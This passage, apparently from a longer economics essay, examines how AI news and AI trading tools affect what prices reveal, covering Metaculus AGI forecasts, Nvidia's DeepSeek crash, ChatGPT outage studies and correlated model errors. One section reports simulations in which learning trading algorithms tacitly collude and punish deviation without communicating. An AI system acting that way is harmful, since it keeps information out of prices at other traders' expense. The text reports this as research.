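At the end of 2024, the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was 2031. By 26 July 2026, it had moved later, to October 2032, according to the site's list of questions, while AI models had improved a great deal. About 1,900 people had submitted forecasts by then. The median for weakly general AI on the same date was 23 August 2028.

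Forecasters may not have become more pessimistic about the rate of progress. The median date was six or seven years away at the end of 2024 and a little over six years away in July 2026. If people think an event has the same chance of happening every year, and it doesn't happen, their median date moves one year later each year. A constant chance of about 10.5% a year puts the median a little over six years away. On this reading, the new models were about as impressive as forecasters had expected, or they impressed people without bringing the robot requirement much closer to being met.

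Metaculus forecasts avoid the discounting, interest and collateral that complicate market prices, but forecasters have less incentive to be accurate. They earn points and a reputation instead of money, and some will lose interest long before 2032. Forecasters can also be AI models, two of which took the top places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. A bond trader can't simply use the median as an AI timeline either. Someone who is sure that AI will transform office work by 2029 could still agree with October 2032, because the question also requires AI to assemble a model car.

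## How AI news and AI trading tools change what prices reveal

News about AI leads people to trade, and traders increasingly use AI to decide what to buy and sell. Both can change how much a price reveals by changing the number of informed traders, the amount of noise trading, or the correlation between noise trades and an asset's true value.

### Nvidia and DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that matched OpenAI's o1 on many reasoning tests. On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The company lost about $590 billion in value, then the largest one-day loss in stock market history. The shares rose 9% on Tuesday and fell 4% on Wednesday, which left them 13% below the previous Friday's close. They did not close above that level until June.

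The crash is usually attributed to DeepSeek's low training costs, which suggested that AI companies might need fewer of Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek had published its cost estimate a month earlier, putting the computing cost of the final training run for V3, the model underlying R1, at $5.6 million. The main change over the weekend before the crash was that far more people had heard of DeepSeek, whose app had reached the top of Apple's US download chart. The timing suggests that attention moved the price, but investors may instead have needed those weeks to work out what a technical report meant for chip sales.

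Other share prices fit the explanation about costs. Vistra, which sells electricity to data centres, fell 28%, while Apple and Salesforce, which would benefit from cheaper AI, rose. However, traders who believed a false story about cheap AI would have made the same trades, so these price changes show what traders believed but not whether it was true.

If the fall had been pure noise, it should have reversed once the excitement passed. By Wednesday evening, the shares had regained only about a fifth of Monday's loss, which is weak evidence that investors had learned something. The full recovery in June is little evidence either way, because five months of other news had arrived by then.

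Nvidia's 17% fall could have been reasonable even though large technology companies went on to spend more on data centres in 2025. If a slump in chip demand would have halved Nvidia's value, a 17% fall means that investors raised their estimate of the chance of a slump by 34 percentage points, and an event with a one-in-three chance usually doesn't happen.

Cheaper training should, if anything, bring powerful AI sooner, but anyone who used Nvidia's share price to measure AI timelines would have concluded the opposite that Monday.

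### A memo from 2028

In February 2026 the research firm Citrini published a memo written as if in June 2028. In its story, companies replace white-collar workers with AI, the workers spend less, and companies respond to the weak demand by investing in more AI. Output keeps growing but wages almost disappear, which Citrini called "ghost GDP". The memo went viral and the stock market fell. David Beckworth, who hosts the Mercatus Center podcast, said only that the market had "allegedly" responded to it and that the timing lined up.

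Halperin, his guest, saw the episode as a remarkable sign of how forward-looking markets are. He estimated that the average payment from shares, weighted by value, is 10 or 20 years away. At the 2% growth rate and 7% required return used earlier for shares, nearly nine tenths of a share's value comes from dividends paid after June 2028, so it would be strange if credible news about 2028 had no effect on prices.

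On the opposite reading, a piece of fiction with no new facts moved the market. Halperin himself doubted the memo's economics, because the income that workers lose has to go to someone, and someone has to buy what the economy produces. Beckworth added that the economist Alex Imas had tested the story in several formal models and found that it needed extreme assumptions to work. If Halperin is right about both markets and the memo, prices were forward-looking, but investors were reacting to a mistaken forecast.

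A story without new facts can still contain information if it works out a consequence that investors had missed. In that case, people who sold after reading the memo were noise traders whose orders happened to be positively correlated with value. If the memo was wrong, they only added noise. A market maker who couldn't tell which was true would have lowered prices in both cases. Later data on white-collar pay and consumer spending could show whether the memo was a good forecast, but not how much of one day's fall it caused. It was hard to separate AI's effect from other news even in the bond studies described earlier, which pooled about 30 AI releases.

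### Trading while ChatGPT is down

The effect of AI tools on trading is easier to measure because the tools sometimes stop working. ChatGPT's outages mostly have technical causes unrelated to the stock market, so if trading changes whenever ChatGPT fails, some traders were probably relying on it.

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?*, studied eight ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023, which lasted about two hours on average. Trading volume fell roughly 10% below its usual level, according to Chong in *Generative AI and the stock market*, a Singapore Management University article. The decline appeared only about half an hour after an outage began, so investors were probably using ChatGPT to analyse information rather than to place orders. The decline was larger for companies that had just released news, and larger among institutions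 than among small investors.

In *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, Xiaoxue He (2026) studied 21 ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024, focusing on small investors. The study compares 2,340 US stocks in five-minute intervals during each outage with the same stocks at the same times of day on the previous five trading days.

| | Cheng and colleagues | Xiaoxue He |
|---|---|---|
| Trading volume during outages | about −10% | −5.6% (small investors) |
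| Price impact | lower | −15% |
| Volatility | lower | −9% |
| Explanation | fewer informed trades | less herding by small investors |

The two studies agree on most of the facts but draw opposite conclusions. Cheng and colleagues think ChatGPT helps people trade on real information, so when it is down, market makers face less risk of trading against better-informed investors. They also find that its use makes share prices more informative in the long run. Xiaoxue He thinks ChatGPT gives many small investors the same opinion, so errors that would have cancelled out move the whole market instead.

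Price impact can't settle the disagreement, because a correlation of either sign raises it in the one-round model from the section on value-correlated noise. If the amount of noise stays the same, a 15% fall in price impact would mean the correlation dropped to zero from either +0.61 or −0.61. With ChatGPT working, the price would remove 68% of the uncertainty about value if the correlation was +0.61, and 32% if it was −0.61.

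Later returns are a better test, since a price should reverse after an overreaction but not after informed trades. When ChatGPT was working, heavy selling by small investors predicted falling prices for a few minutes and then a rebound three to five days later. The rebound was weaker during outages, which supports the herding explanation, though most of these differences are only marginally significant.

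The results for purchases differ from those for sales. Prices did not fall back after heavy buying when ChatGPT was working, and three-day returns after heavy buying were significantly worse during outages. By the same test, ChatGPT seems to have made purchases better informed. Xiaoxue He argues that sales are the cleaner test, because people mostly sell shares they already own and so choose more deliberately. She may be right, but the purchase results still count as evidence, though with less weight.

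There is stronger evidence that ChatGPT makes share prices move together. A single common factor explained 17% of five-minute price movements across the market when ChatGPT was working normally and 11.4% during outages. Market-wide volatility fell by 27.5% during outages, while company-specific volatility fell by 12.1%. But prices that move together aren't necessarily wrong, because investors who all understand the same news correctly also trade alike.

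ChatGPT may have improved prices at first and worsened them later. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* sets out a model in which wider use of these tools first improves prices and then worsens them, as users' shared errors outweigh the extra information. In the paper's data, the gains for companies most exposed to ChatGPT peaked about ten and a half months after its launch, around mid-October 2023. All eight outages that Cheng and colleagues studied came before that peak, while the later outage study runs to the end of 2024. This difference in timing can explain only part of the disagreement between the two studies, because at least nine of the 21 outages in the later one also came before the peak.

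The effect of AI tools on prices also seems to depend on how people use them. Lin Peng and co-authors compared AI-written posts on two investment sites between 2022 and 2024. On Seeking Alpha, where editors select the articles, AI-written content made prices more informative. On WallStreetBets, an unmoderated message board, people turned to AI when small investors were already buying heavily, and the posts amplified noise trading.

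### When many traders ask the same model

Cheap analysis lets more people study a company, but they may all make the same mistake. Suppose that N traders each estimate a share's value, and that each estimate has an error as variable as the value itself. Any two traders' errors have a correlation of c. If the price reflects the average of their estimates, then

informativeness = 1 / (1 + c + (1 − c)/N)

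This leaves out strategic trading, but it shows how the two effects compete:

| Number of traders | Variance removed if errors are independent | Variance removed if c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 57% |
| 4 | 80% | 62% |
| 20 | 95% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 67% |

With a correlation of one half, a group of traders, however large, is no more informative than two who work independently. If only one person has been studying a small company and 20 others start asking a chatbot about it, the price becomes more informative. But if four independent analysts working for a large company's shareholders give up their own research and join 20 chatbot users, the price's informativeness falls from 80% to 66%. AI tools may therefore help most with the prices of neglected shares and do the most harm to the prices of widely studied ones, which probably include shares in the big AI companies.

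A correlation of one half is realistic, at least in one experiment. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and measured the part of each decision that the gap between price and value could not explain. For a single model, this part had a variance of 0.021. Averaging over more and more models could reduce the variance only to 0.010, about the same as averaging two independent models. The unexplained part is not necessarily all error, because a model might have good reasons to respond to recent price trends or other features of a scenario.

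*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested more than 350 models and found that they share errors outside trading too. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors. Ross and colleagues found that the company made no clear difference and that more capable models behaved more alike, but their evidence on this point is thinner because their 21 pairs come from only seven models.

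Ross and colleagues also simulated a market in which language models traded a share alongside noise traders. The share's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90, and each model received a noisy estimate of it. The more models took part, the more closely the price followed the true value. The researchers then gave every model eight comments per round claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high. With these comments, the average pricing error in a market of only language models was five to seven times as large as in a market of only noise traders.

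Both results depend on the setup. The models were told roughly what the share was worth, so the experiment does not show that they could have worked it out themselves. Every trader also received the same false claim in every round, whereas real investors also read people who disagree. In addition, a steady bias harms a price's informativeness less than its accuracy. An observer who knew that the price was always 27% below the true value could correct for it, but shared errors that come and go are harder to correct.

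Real investors do seem to follow similar signals. After ChatGPT's release, small investors' trades quickly came to match the sentiment that AI tools extracted from news, and the match disappeared during outages, according to WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025). But people who use the same tool can get different answers. *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Ecker, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that differences between users explained most of the variation in the answers. Users' errors should therefore be less correlated than the correlation between models suggests.

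If thousands of people overvalue a share because of the same error, an independent analyst can profit by selling it to them, just as Kyle's informed trader profits from noise traders. That profit could keep some people doing independent research even when a chatbot's analysis is nearly free. But the analyst can lose money in the short run. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, warns that when many models trade on the same false pattern, their orders can make the pattern look real for a while.

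### Algorithms that learn to trade cautiously

AI traders can also make prices less informative even when they value assets correctly. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a repeated version of Kyle's model, with two informed traders in the main case. Both know the asset's exact value. If they compete, each buys or sells aggressively, and the price reveals much of what they know. If they acted as a cartel, they would trade less, reveal less and earn more. For a given price impact, two traders in a cartel order a quarter less in total than two competing traders.

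In Kyle's original model, a perfect cartel is equivalent to a single informed trader, so the price would remove 50% of the uncertainty instead of the 67% it removes with two competing traders. With four traders, collusion would lower the figure from 80% to 50%.

The traders in the simulations are algorithms that know nothing about economics and can't communicate. Each uses *Q-learning*, a simple form of learning by trial and error:

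1. The algorithm keeps a table with an estimate of how profitable each order size is in each situation. A situation consists of the last price, the last value and the current value.
2. It usually chooses the order with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random. The random choices become rarer over time.
3. After each trade, it moves its estimate for that order 1% of the way towards the profit it has just made plus the discounted value of the best order in the next situation.

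Across a wide range of conditions, the algorithms ended up earning more than they would have under competition, but less than a perfect cartel would. As their excess profits rose, prices became less informative. Dou and colleagues identify two mechanisms.

When there is little noise trading and many other investors trade without regard to news, each algorithm can tell from the price whether the other traded aggressively. The algorithms learn to trade cautiously while price moves are moderate, and aggressively after a large one. This response punishes any algorithm that stops trading cautiously, although nobody programmed it as a punishment.

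When there is a lot of noise trading, the algorithms become cautious because they mistake bad luck for a bad strategy. Suppose aggressive trading earns 10 on average and cautious trading earns 9. If noise traders buy at the same time as an aggressive algorithm, the algorithm pays too much, and its estimate for aggressive trading might fall to 8. It then switches to cautious trading and rarely trades aggressively again, so the estimate stays too low. If a lucky run raised the estimate to 12 instead, the algorithm would keep trading aggressively and learn the real value. Dou and colleagues call this mechanism "artificial stupidity". The algorithms benefit from it because they all become cautious together.

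In the earlier models, more noise trading leads informed traders to place larger orders, which offsets the noise's effect on how much the price reveals. The second mechanism weakens this result, because learning algorithms may instead respond to noise by trading more cautiously. Having more of these algorithms would make prices more informative, since collusion weakens as the number of informed traders rises.

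These simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds of trading to settle, in a market whose rules never changed, and no real market is that stable. Dou and colleagues reply that hedge funds already train algorithms in simulated markets before using them, so the long learning period could happen in advance. Still, the simulations show only that such collusion is possible.

*Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (Brown, 2025) objects to the word "collusion" because the Wharton paper says there is no agreement, communication or intent. The objection matters for the law but not for what prices reveal, because an informed trader who limits his trading keeps information out of the price whatever his reasons.

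Collusion among language models would also be hard to detect from prices alone. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) had language models trade in a *double auction*, where buyers and sellers both post offers. People in such experiments reliably find nearly all the worthwhile trades, but none of the three groups of models did as well. If language models can miss the competitive price without colluding, a price above it isn't enough to show collusion.

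### AI systems as forecasters

AI could also make prices more informative by producing good forecasts cheaply. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the best language model on its ForecastBench test had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the result, so lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to everyone, a system built by the start-up Mantic came eighth in summer 2025. AI systems took the top two places in September 2026, the first time one had won.

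One season's ranking is partly luck. Two AI systems at the top also aren't fully independent evidence, because systems built on similar models tend to be right or wrong together. The questions resolve within months, so success on them doesn't show that AI can forecast its own effects on the economy decades ahead.

Cheap AI forecasts could make the biggest difference in small prediction markets. In the example from the previous section, an informed trader could expect to earn about $1,000 from a contract. That wouldn't pay for a week of a skilled analyst's time, but it would easily cover a $50 AI forecast, so more contracts could attract at least one informed trader. The benefit would be smaller for distant questions, because having money tied up for a long time without earning interest can deter traders from correcting a price, even when the forecast is cheap.

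Automated traders are already active in these markets, but many of them exploit inconsistent prices rather than forecast events. Oriol Saguillo and colleagues estimated in 2025 that traders had made about $40 million on Polymarket from such inconsistencies, such as a set of outcomes whose prices don't add up to a dollar. Software is well suited to this kind of trading, which makes prices more consistent with one another but not necessarily more accurate about the event.

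Nobody seems to have measured whether AI forecasters have made prediction markets more accurate. If prices on Polymarket or Kalshi responded more slowly to news during outages of the main language models, that would suggest AI traders normally speed up the response. To learn whether AI traders also make prices more accurate, researchers would have to compare the prices with outcomes.
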